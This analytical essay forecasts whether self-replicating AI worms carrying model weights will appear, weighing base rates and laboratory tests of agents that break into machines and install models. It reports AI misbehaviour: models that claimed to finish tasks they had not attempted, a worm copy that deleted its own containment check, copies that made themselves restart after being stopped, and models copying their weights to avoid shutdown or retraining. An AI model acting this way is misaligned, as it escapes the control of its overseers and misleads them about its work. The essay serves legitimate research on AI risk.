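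The prediction was right about the date and about the 15 minutes, but not about the thirty seconds. It was only partly right about the method. Slammer had no list of targets and picked addresses at random. It was fast because the whole worm fitted into a single small packet of data, which an infected machine could send out thousands of times a second without waiting for a reply. (The model that Air and colleagues copied is about 300 million times as large, so nobody should expect an AI worm to spread like Slammer.)

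### A prediction that did not

People predicted epidemics on mobile phones before any phone worm existed. *Will Wireless Equal More Viruses?* (International Herald Tribune, 1999) quoted the research firm Gartner as expecting that "chaos will reign in the not too distant future", once companies had to clean viruses off phones as well as networks. After Cabir appeared in 2004, experts immediately forecast a wave of phone malware, according to *Cell Phone Viruses* (Naraine, 2005).

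By June 2005, Gartner had become more careful. It forecast that no fast-spreading phone worm would appear before the end of 2007. It said such a worm would require infectable smartphones to reach 30% of the market and 30% of mobile users to receive emails with attachments regularly. The Register's *World is safe from mobile viruses for a few more years* (2005) presented the forecast as good news, while TechSpot warned that the key conditions for a Slammer-style attack on phones should exist around the end of 2007.

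Gartner's date held up, but the epidemic that others expected did not happen. By 2007 the number of known malicious programs for phones had risen from 1 to more than 350. Hypponen still called them "little more than a nuisance", though he thought they could become as bad as PC malware in the years ahead. None of the seventeen major worms up to 2023 was a phone worm.

Hypponen's article contains a likely reason. None of the phone malware known at the time exploited a software flaw. It all depended on persuading people to accept a file. Cabir's repeated prompts led many to accept, but this was still a slow way to spread. Phone malware was also rarer in Japan and South Korea, where carriers restricted what people could install. The count of 350 programs measured how many people were writing phone malware, and was little evidence of whether any of it could infect phones faster than owners cleaned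 them.

Both predictions had a real basis, but the one by Staniford and colleagues depended only on an existing kind of worm getting faster. About two major worms were appearing each year, and the machines that a faster one would infect were already online. The phone worm prediction depended on there being many more smartphones and a better way to infect them. An AI worm falls between the two cases. It can exploit flaws without anyone clicking, as Slammer did, but it needs hosts with suitable GPUs, which may be as scarce today as smartphones were in 2005. Two examples can't give a success rate for worm predictions, particularly since both are famous.

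### What base rate to use

Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms that cost at least $1 billion between 2009 and 2025, and estimate a probability of around 13% a year. This estimate is sensitive to how worms are counted. Both worms came from the same leak, and treating them as one episode would lower the estimate to about 6%. Counting all seventeen major worms from 1998 to 2023 gives an average of about two every three years, while counting the waves of Shai-Hulud individually gives several a year.

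None of these worms carried a model, so a forecaster might prefer to count only worms that carry model weights. If nobody has confirmed one yet, dividing the count by the number of years gives a probability of zero, which is clearly too low for something that has only recently become possible.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way around this. It assumes that the event has the same unknown probability in every period, and that before seeing any data the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* events in *n* periods, the probability of an event in the next period is then

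(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The rule in effect adds two imaginary periods to the record, one with an event and one without. Suppose the count starts in 2023, around when capable open-weight language models became widely available. Counting 2026 as a full year gives four years without a worm, so the probability of one appearing in the next year is 1/6, or about 17%.

Now suppose that the count starts with the Toronto demonstration in June 2026 and goes by months. After six quiet months, the probability for the next month is 1/8. If that month is quiet too, the probability for the following one drops to 1/9, and so on. The chance of getting through a whole year without a worm is

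7/8 × 8/9 × … × 18/19 = 7/19,

or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of a worm. More generally, after *n* quiet periods the chance of at least one event in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The two answers differ in when the count starts and in how long a period is. The table separates these two differences. Where a period is one year, six months counts as half a period.

| Quiet time so far | Length of a period | Chance for the first year, before any data | Chance for the next year |
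|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | Year | 50% | 17% |
| Four years | Month | 92% | 20% |
| Six months | Year | 50% | 40% |
| Six months | Month | 92% | 63% |

The length of a period hardly matters with four years of data, but it matters a lot with six months, because most of the answer then comes from the starting assumption. Assuming that all monthly probabilities are equally likely implies a 92% chance of a worm in the first year, before any evidence is considered. Six months without a worm only lower the chance for the following year to 63%.

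The rule would also give a 63% chance to anything else that had not happened for six months. Six months after Staniford's post, it would have given a 63% chance of a very fast worm in the following year, and Slammer appeared near the end of that year. Six months after Cabir, it would have given the same chance of a phone epidemic on Slammer's scale, but none occurred.

The four-year count is therefore easier to defend, but its serious weakness is assuming that a worm was as likely in 2023 as in 2026, although the open-weight models of 2023 were far worse at breaking into computers. If the early years hardly count, the probability should be higher. Counting two quiet years would give 25%, and counting one would give 33%. On the other hand, the rule starts from a 50% chance for the first year, which is high for an event that has never happened. A worm may also have been spreading unnoticed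 during a month counted as quiet.

I would start from the yearly count's estimate of about 17% and adjust it for evidence about models, attackers and defenders. This estimate has the advantage of being stable. If 2027 passes without a worm, it falls only to 14%, while the estimate from the monthly count falls from 63% to 39%.

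## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves

Most of the evidence about models comes from experiments in which researchers tell an AI agent to copy itself to another computer and count how often it succeeds. Success rates have risen quickly since 2024, but they depend heavily on how much the researchers did for the agent beforehand. Some gave it a password, most chose its target, and all supplied hardware that could run the model.

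### Copying without breaking in

Two early studies came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Each agent had to start a separate working copy of itself on the machine it was already using. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten. The researchers warned that such systems might eventually take control of more computers and "form an AI species".

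The test was much too easy to support that warning. The agents already had their own weights and permission to use the machine. They had to copy files, start programs and fix errors, which took roughly 30 steps. They didn't have to break into anything or find a GPU. Under METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, they would also have had to earn the money for new computing power.

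In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models on a somewhat harder version of the task. Each agent had to copy its own model weights and agent program into a new container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. The researchers gave it login details for a service that provided the container and a suitable GPU. They left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent program ran in the new container and responded to messages.

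Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded seven times each. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 models may also be capable of succeeding, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials.

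These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on similar tasks and found little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues replied that the companies' harnesses had probably failed to bring out what the models could do, and they published their own harness so others could check. They also found that success rates rose with a model's score on a general benchmark (correlation of about 0.69). If that pattern holds, models will get better at copying themselves even if nobody trains them to do it.

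Both studies tested only the installation step, under easy conditions. For example, the containers in the 2025 study were all on one physical server. This level of replication is well short of the top of Raizada and colleagues' SOCK scale.

### Testing the parts separately

The tasks in the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, also from 2025, are harder, but agents do not have to complete them in sequence. The benchmark has 65 tasks in 20 families, covering the four requirements for replication listed earlier. The institute ran the tasks in a closed environment with simulated outside services, such as banks and cloud providers.

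The institute tested seven models. The best one, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks. This score is lenient because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score above 50%.

The models failed every attempt at a simulated identity check like those banks use. They also had trouble stealing well-protected weights and setting up copies that would keep running. Identity checks and weight security would obstruct an agent trying to rent servers after escaping from a lab. Neither would stop a worm that carried open weights and ran on hacked computers, so the low scores are less reassuring about that kind of worm than they seem.

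The AI Security Institute reasons that a model probably can't replicate, at least by the route the institute considered, if it can't do all of the component tasks. But the scores may understate what the models could do, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, and others refused to continue once they identified the environment as simulated.

According to the institute's figures, which Air and colleagues cite, measured replication capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

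### Breaking in and installing a model

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested AI agents on breaking into a machine and copying a model onto it as one continuous task. In the main experiment, the agent ran in one container and its target in another. The researchers gave the agent standard Linux tools, named its target and told it what to install there, but left it to find the one flaw they had planted in the target. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, including later stages with other targets.

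The table shows how each model did against the first target. Many models sometimes refused the task, and the published rates exclude those runs. The last column counts them as failures.

| Model in control | Weights it installed | Working copies, refusals left out | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
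| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
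| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

News reports focused on the success rate of Anthropic's models, which rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. That rise is too large to be due to chance, even with only 36 runs for each of the two models. But Claude and GPT were installing Qwen's weights, which the researchers had placed on the attacking machine, not their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, had the highest rate of copying itself, at 33%.

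The rise is also weak evidence of better hacking, because the target was easy enough that even the oldest Claude model tested always broke in. Later Claude models got better at copying a large model to another machine and setting it up there. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but copied the weights across in only 8 and got the model working in 2. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs and copied the weights in 32, but got the model working in only 6. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and got the model working in 29.

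Breaking in was still an obstacle for the Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 28 of its 48 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of those 28, so getting better at either hacking or installation would raise its success rate. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and did no extra training, so an attacker who started with the same model might do better with a specialized harness or further training.

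If a person releases the worm, the rates without refusals are more informative, because an attacker can reword the task or train the refusals away. An attacker who did neither would lose many copies to refusals. In one later stage of the experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs.

### Can the copies make copies?

A worm's copies have to work about as well as the original. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over and used them to attack a new target. Again excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

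Each stage in this test started from a success at the previous one, so the chance that an unaided chain succeeds is the product of the three rates, or about 0.1%. Retries would raise that figure a lot, for the reasons given earlier.

The researchers also ran a chain without saved states, using Qwen3.6-27B on four machines rented from cloud providers. They gave the model one instruction on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and started the new copy, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third then did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working.

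One chain can't show how often this would happen. If each step had the 33% success rate from the first experiment, all three would succeed about 4% of the time without retries. The chain had nearly everything that defines a weight-carrying worm, with two main exceptions. The agents did not search for targets, because the researchers had set up each machine to recognise the next one by the same name, and the machines' owners had agreed to take part.

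### A worm in a model company network

The Toronto worm had to look for targets, because it started on one machine inside a test network and had no information about the others. Guan and colleagues built the network from 33 virtual machines, simulated computers that each had their own operating system, to resemble a company network with Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. The flaws were either well-known software bugs or mistakes such as weak passwords and badly set permissions.

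The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers didn't retrain the model, but their harness helped it a lot by dividing each attack into phases, keeping notes on what the model had tried, supplying guidance on relevant techniques and sharing stolen passwords between copies. The researchers think earlier studies underestimated small models because those studies used simpler harnesses.

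The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human input after the start.

| Stage | Success rate | Average number of hosts after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | 82% of attempts | 31.3 of 33 |
| Gain administrator control | 44% of attempts | 23.1 of 33 |
| Launch a working copy of the worm | 88% of hosts under its control | 20.4 of 33 |

The worm copied itself to 62% of the network on average. Guan and colleagues also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. The 73.8% is apparently the share of hosts with an identified flaw. The average run reached about five generations, and two runs reached a seventh.

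The first two rates in the table both apply to all attempts, so about 39% of attempts led to a new copy (0.44 × 0.88), close to the 37% that Clark calculated. About two-thirds of the failures at the exploitation stage came from faulty attack code, and another quarter came from failing to locate the flaw exactly. The worm did worst against web applications, Windows machines and targets that required a stolen password, with success rates between 34% and 49%.

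Retries helped, but less than they would if every attempt were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 44% chance of success, would succeed at least once 94% of the time, but after a week the worm had not gained control of 30% of the hosts. It may have run out of time on some of them. But its average success rate was higher when each host counted equally, at 52% for known software bugs and 55% for other weaknesses, which suggests that the failures were concentrated on a few difficult machines.

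Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on these hosts. It had access to published descriptions of the flaws, including exploit instructions for at least two of them. The result therefore shows that a small model can use new public information soon after it appears, but not that it can discover new flaws. This speed matters because many owners take weeks or months to install a patch.

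### Where the Toronto worm's model ran

In the worm's design, captured GPU hosts run the model for all the other copies. In the 15 week-long runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test machines, because Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for all 15 networks. When the worm captured one of the five machines designated as GPU hosts, it launched extra copies as if it had gained a GPU.

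The team tested model installation separately, on the same five hosts with real GPUs attached. This time they gave the worm administrator access from the start. It installed the model and launched a copy that could use it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When the copy didn't need its own model, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded. Multiplying 69% by the 44% rate for gaining control suggests that the worm would turn a vulnerable GPU host into an independent base in about 30% of attempts. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

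The worm's design may have no single point of failure, as the paper says, but the week-long runs did not test this. In those runs, copies passed their requests back along the chain of infection to the first machine, which was connected to the pool. Nobody tested whether the worm would survive losing that machine by switching to models on captured hosts.

The shared pool also makes the worm's speed hard to interpret. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and the number of infected machines at first grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially. One likely reason is that the pool could handle only about ten requests at a time for each network, however many copies were waiting. A real worm might start with less computing power than that and gain more with each GPU host it captured. The authors warn that an attacker starting with a single GPU could be slower.

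### When the researchers tried to stop it

An accident in one run showed what removing such a worm might involve. Guan and colleagues had mistakenly packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

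The team left this run out of its main results, and the run does not show how often a worm would find such passwords. It does show why defenders would have to change stolen passwords as well as remove copies. In two other runs, a copy set itself up to restart if someone stopped it, although it had not been instructed to. This is some evidence of the persistence that models lacked in *RepliBench*, though no security software was looking for it on these machines.

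The worm also removed one of its own safety checks. The researchers had written the check to stop the worm from starting outside the test environment, but it also blocked some copies inside the environment by mistake. Several times, the copy that had launched a blocked one found the check and deleted it. The worm stayed contained because the real barriers were outside the machines it could control. A less careful team that relied on a kill switch in the worm's own code could release it by accident.

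These copies sometimes changed their code, but they all used the same model. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models could evolve by changing their own weights or by training offspring. Small models could do so in principle, and selection improved them. But Hintze judged that it was still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. For now, a forecaster can reasonably assume that a worm's model would improve only if somebody replaced it with a better one.

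### Copying without an instruction

In the studies so far, researchers told the agents to replicate. The results therefore measure how well agents can copy themselves but not how likely they are to try without being told to, which also affects the chance of an escape.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models in two situations, with ten trials of each. The agents managed an online service on a cluster of computers. In one situation, the service became overloaded and the agent had to restore it. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions never mentioned replication. The researchers concluded that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication.

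That conclusion is too strong, because starting more copies is the normal way to handle an overloaded service, and the agents did it with access they already had. When the model was hosted, as Claude is, the new copies didn't contain its weights. The most relevant finding is that some agents in the second situation set up a separate version of the service, out of reach of the process that was shutting it down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials, but it had been instructed to keep the service running, so it may simply have been following those instructions.

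The results also varied a lot with the situation, which a single score for a model's tendency to replicate would hide. When the service was overloaded, Qwen 2.5 72B started more copies than it needed in all ten trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. When the service was being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in nine trials and Qwen in none.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in nine of ten trials, but in only two of ten after they told it not to use the cluster's resources. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, it started copies in three. They report that the threat made the model more willing to break the rule, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance.

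In laboratory tests, models have sometimes tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. The 2025 study by Pan and colleagues includes cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without being instructed to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Air and colleagues also note that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. These results give little basis for estimating how often a deployed model would try to copy itself, because researchers created the conditions that prompted the attempts.

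### What the laboratories left out

The experiments on copying a model differ in which parts of the problem they included.

| Experiment | Did the agent have to break in? | Did it have to find targets? | Did the new machine run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | No | No | Yes, on the same machine as the original |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Yes | No | Yes |
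| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT | Yes | No | Yes, but a different model from the attacker |
| Guan and colleagues, week-long runs | Yes | Yes, among 33 vulnerable hosts | No |
| Guan and colleagues, GPU test | No | No | Yes |

None of the tests in the table, which leaves out prompt worms such as Morris II, combined all three parts. Each part worked separately with models that anyone can download, so a skilled team could probably combine them in a laboratory. It would be harder to get the result to work on real networks, which differ from all these laboratories in three important ways.

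The laboratory targets had planted flaws. Guan and colleagues call the density of flaws in their network artificial and say they didn't test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones. If only one machine in ten had a flaw the worm could use, the share of attempts that led to a new copy would fall from about 39% to about 4%. The network also let every machine contact every other one, whereas many companies divide their networks to prevent this.

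The laboratories had hardware that could run the models, so no experiment has measured how often a worm would find such hardware in the wild. Smaller models would run on more machines, and Zhou and Freeman have since tested models on much cheaper devices.

Finally, the machines had no antivirus or other software to actively block an attack, and no staff were trying to remove copies as they appeared. The results therefore can't be used to calculate a reproduction number.

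Michael Agee, an outside expert who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the Toronto worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026). He thought that even basic monitoring could detect its network scans and repeated break-in attempts. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University said that ordinary measures such as patching software promptly, using strong passwords and requiring a second login step would still help. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology was more worried, because patching one flaw would not stop the worm.

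Hutchins and Vazdar can both be right, because a machine with no usable flaws left is safe from the worm even if others are not. The worm's reach in practice depends on how many machines still have a flaw that a small model can exploit, and researchers can't estimate that number from a test network with a flaw planted on every machine.

Experts raised similar doubts about the Palisade study. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". Others pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is good for a worm that carries a very large model but weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which has less than a quarter of the parameters of the 119 GB model and copied itself more often.

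The researchers accept most of these limits but argue that they will matter less over time. Air and colleagues say their main contribution was to show what can happen after a break-in, and they add that AI models are getting better at breaking in. Guan and colleagues say their worm was easy to detect because they deliberately gave it no way to hide. They also chose not to let it use stolen accounts with hosted AI models, which could have given it a stronger model and more computing power.

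A determined attacker could improve on these designs, and both studies used models that are now out of date. But a worm that scans more slowly, uses less of a GPU or limits its file transfers to avoid notice will also make fewer copies each day. The experiments didn't measure this tradeoff. Whether lasting longer would make up for the slower spread depends on how closely people watch the machines, and no one was watching the laboratory networks.

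## Extrapolating the trend in small models: Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026

An AI worm on household devices would not need data-centre GPUs, and few owners would be watching for it. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman tested parts of such a worm on cheap hardware. They then extrapolated the progress of small models and estimated that one could direct the whole process by the end of the year.

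### Three separate tests

One test measured whether a model could get another model running on an unfamiliar machine, where fixed programs often fail. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to set up another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine kinds of hardware. These included a Jetson Nano (a small, low-powered circuit board) and a machine with an RTX 4090 (a powerful gaming GPU), according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Qwen got the model running on eight of the nine.

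Despite that result, fewer than eight in nine attempts succeed. When the researchers ran six successive generations of Qwen agents on the setup task, the first generation completed it only 45% of the time. Later generations inherited notes on earlier agents' attempts and errors, and succeeded 61–84% of the time. The weights never changed, so a worm could get better at installation as it spread while still running the same model. Letting Qwen ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for help made no difference, because Qwen didn't ask useful questions.

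For another test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 GB of memory, too little for Google's Gemma 4 26B, a model with 26 billion parameters. So the researchers split the model by hand and put two of its layers, the successive stages of its computation, on each box. Every token (a word or piece of a word) had to pass through all 15 boxes. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

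A single box could run only a much weaker model. Saxton tested a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that runs his house lights and also has 4 GB of memory. He gave the model a list of three devices it could control, and it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

The last test measured whether a worm could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted the worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up Llama 3.1 8B on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that could direct the full cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, the true chance of reaching all eight under these conditions could be anywhere from about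 30% to 99%.

| Test | Who or what did the work | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Running on 8 of 9 types |
| TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 tokens a second across 15 boxes |
| Spreading | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

Every device in the spreading test had an open debugging port that let anyone run commands without logging in, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to exploit a flaw or steal a password. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), an entry on The Dispute Index, a site that catalogues public disputes.

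A more serious limit is that GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices and ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm, so it was not a weight-carrying worm. The model the worm left on each device was also far weaker than GLM-5.2, which directed it.

### From a trend line to a date

If a small model could do what GLM-5.2 did, hijacked devices could run the directing model themselves. Zhou and Freeman used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate when this might happen. The ECI is a general score from the research organisation Epoch AI and, according to Clark, covers more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch assumes that a model's result on each benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. At launch, Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored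 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 150.

虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the details of the trend. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters and found a gain of about 13.7 points a year. If the line now stands at *S* and GLM-5.2 scores *G*, small models should catch up in

(*G* − *S*)/13.7 years.

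The post appeared 80 days before the end of the year. The line rises by 3.0 points in 80 days, so the projection works only if the line was no more than about three points below GLM-5.2 in mid-October.

Because the gap is so small, the date is very sensitive to errors in the scores. Each point of error moves it by 27 days. If the true gap were six points instead of three, small models would catch up around 20 March 2027. If there were no gap, they would already have caught up when the post appeared.

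The line fits the data well, with an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Even so, if the models were spread evenly over two years, a typical model would lie about 1.8 points from the line, which is seven weeks of progress. The choice of models could also have raised the R². If the researchers used only models that set a new record for their size, the scores could only go up, and most series of that kind fit a straight line quite well. A good fit to past models also doesn't show that the next ones will continue the trend.

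Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) repeated their condition that small models continue to improve at the same rate, and reported that some security measures had been removed for the tests.

### Is a general score a good guide to replication?

The ECI measures general ability, and 虎嗅网 warns against reading it as a success rate for attacks. In the laboratory, Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between models' scores on a general benchmark and how well the models copied themselves, so the scores accounted for only about half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

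The jump from 16% to 81% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the Palisade tests is further evidence of this. The two models were only three months apart, and the small-model trend adds just 3.4 points in that time, so models that are close on a general index can be very far apart at this task.

Using GLM-5.2 as the only threshold adds another uncertainty. It was the only open-weight model to pass, so the lowest score at which a model can pass lies between GLM-5.2's score and that of the strongest model that failed. If those two scores are far apart, a small model might pass well before it matches GLM-5.2.

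On the other hand, a small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still fail. The small models in the tests could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Many benchmarks consist of short, separate questions, so a small model could catch up on those while remaining less reliable over a long task. The projection could therefore be too early as well as too late, which is a reason to widen the range of dates on both sides.

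Small models' success at replication itself is a more direct measure. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only two months before the study came out. That was higher than the rate of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but far below that of Opus 4.6.

On this one test, the skills of hosted models appeared within about half a year in a model that anyone can download. The samples are small, and the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, but the direction is hard to dispute. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert who commented on the study, told Live Science that the "genuinely new" part was the trajectory.

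These results also suggest that the projected threshold depends on the type of machine being attacked. Qwen3.6-27B had passed the May test five months before Zhou and Freeman wrote that models of this size could not yet complete the process reliably. Both findings can be right, because the May study used machines with data-centre GPUs, while Zhou and Freeman used Android devices. They made it trivial to break into the devices, but installing a model on Android is harder.

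A forecaster should therefore treat "small models can replicate" as already true on GPU servers with easy flaws, and consider household devices separately. On 5 December 2026, the projected date for household devices was almost four weeks away. A new small model could reach GLM-5.2's score before that date without anyone repeating the spreading test with it.

### Could a copy spread over 15 boxes double in days?

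Zhou and Freeman suggest a doubling time of days, which is surprising for a model that writes 0.39 tokens a second. According to 虎嗅网, they estimate that the 26-billion-parameter model would take 71–150 hours to set up inference once, and the 9-billion-parameter model 28–51 hours. The larger model's times are consistent with its measured speed, since it would produce about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours and 210,000 in 150, a believable number for a long session of trying commands and fixing errors.

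If each copy makes another in 71–150 hours and nobody removes any, the population doubles every three to six days. This assumes that every setup succeeds and that one setup is enough for a new copy. The table relaxes both assumptions by counting a failed setup as taking as long as a successful one and the smaller model as needing five boxes.

| Assumption | 26B model on 15 boxes | 9B model on 5 boxes |
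|---|---|---|
| Every setup succeeds | 3–6 days | 1–2 days |
| 84% of setups succeed | 4–7 days | 1–3 days |
| 45% of setups succeed | 7–14 days | 3–5 days |
| Every box needs its own setup, and all succeed | 44–94 days | 6–11 days |

Doubling would take between six weeks and three months if the larger model had to work out the installation separately on each of 15 boxes, but it probably wouldn't have to, because many boxes are identical. Once one installation worked, an ordinary script could repeat it on the others. The experiment with inherited notes suggests that a worm could also pass on what it had learned. A doubling time of days is possible, but mostly on kinds of device the worm has already encountered, where fixed code does much of the installation and the AI model adds less.

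The estimate also depends on which small model the worm carries. Gemma 4 26B is fast for its size because it uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. If speed depends mainly on computation, Qwen3.6-27B would take nearly seven times as long, and one setup would take roughly three to six weeks. So a small model could match GLM-5.2's score by the projected date and still be too slow for TV boxes.

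The test used 15 TV boxes on one local network, but few homes have 15 of them, so a copy in the wild would have to run across many homes. The extra delay would be tolerable, because the model already takes about 2.6 seconds per token, and adding 50 milliseconds for each of the 15 hand-offs would slow it by about a quarter.

Keeping all 15 boxes running would be harder. If each is switched on and connected 95% of the time, all 15 are available at once only 46% of the time. And if a box stays infected for 100 days on average, a copy will lose its first box after about a week. If losing one box ends the copy, then by the earlier formula R would be between about 1.1 and 2.3 if every setup succeeded, and between 0.5 and 1 if 45% did. The worm would then barely grow, or would die out, even if owners took more than three months on average to clean a box.

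A worm could avoid this by keeping spare boxes. Petals, a public system for running a model across volunteers' computers, can already route around a computer that drops out, and 量子位 compares the researchers' method to it. But each copy of the worm would have to capture more boxes to have spares.

### Two million TV boxes

Insecure household devices are plentiful. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that follow an operator's commands), had more than two million at its peak, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes and cheap routers, according to 量子位. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that an older botnet, Mirai, took over more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and passed 600,000 that November. It also describes a police operation in March 2026 against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices.

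All this happened without AI models on the devices. It shows that an attacker can reach far more household devices than the few dozen machines in the laboratory studies. But most of the devices in the March operation were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, which usually have much less memory than a TV box. They could pass a worm along but would contribute little to running its model.

Zhou and Freeman calculated what an AI worm could do with a botnet the size of Kimwolf. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens a second each, these would produce 52,000 tokens a second. 量子位 reports a total of 80,000, which would require 0.6 tokens a second from each copy. The 0.39 figure came from an unoptimised setup, so the higher total may assume a faster one. The difference has little effect on a forecast, because how fast a worm spreads depends on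 the speed of each copy.

Both Chinese reports compare the whole network's computing power to that of about 40 H100s, a common type of data-centre GPU. At the rate mentioned earlier of $1–2 an hour for one suitable GPU, renting 40 would cost about $1,000–2,000 a day, so a criminal who wants computing power doesn't need to hijack two million boxes and split a model among them.

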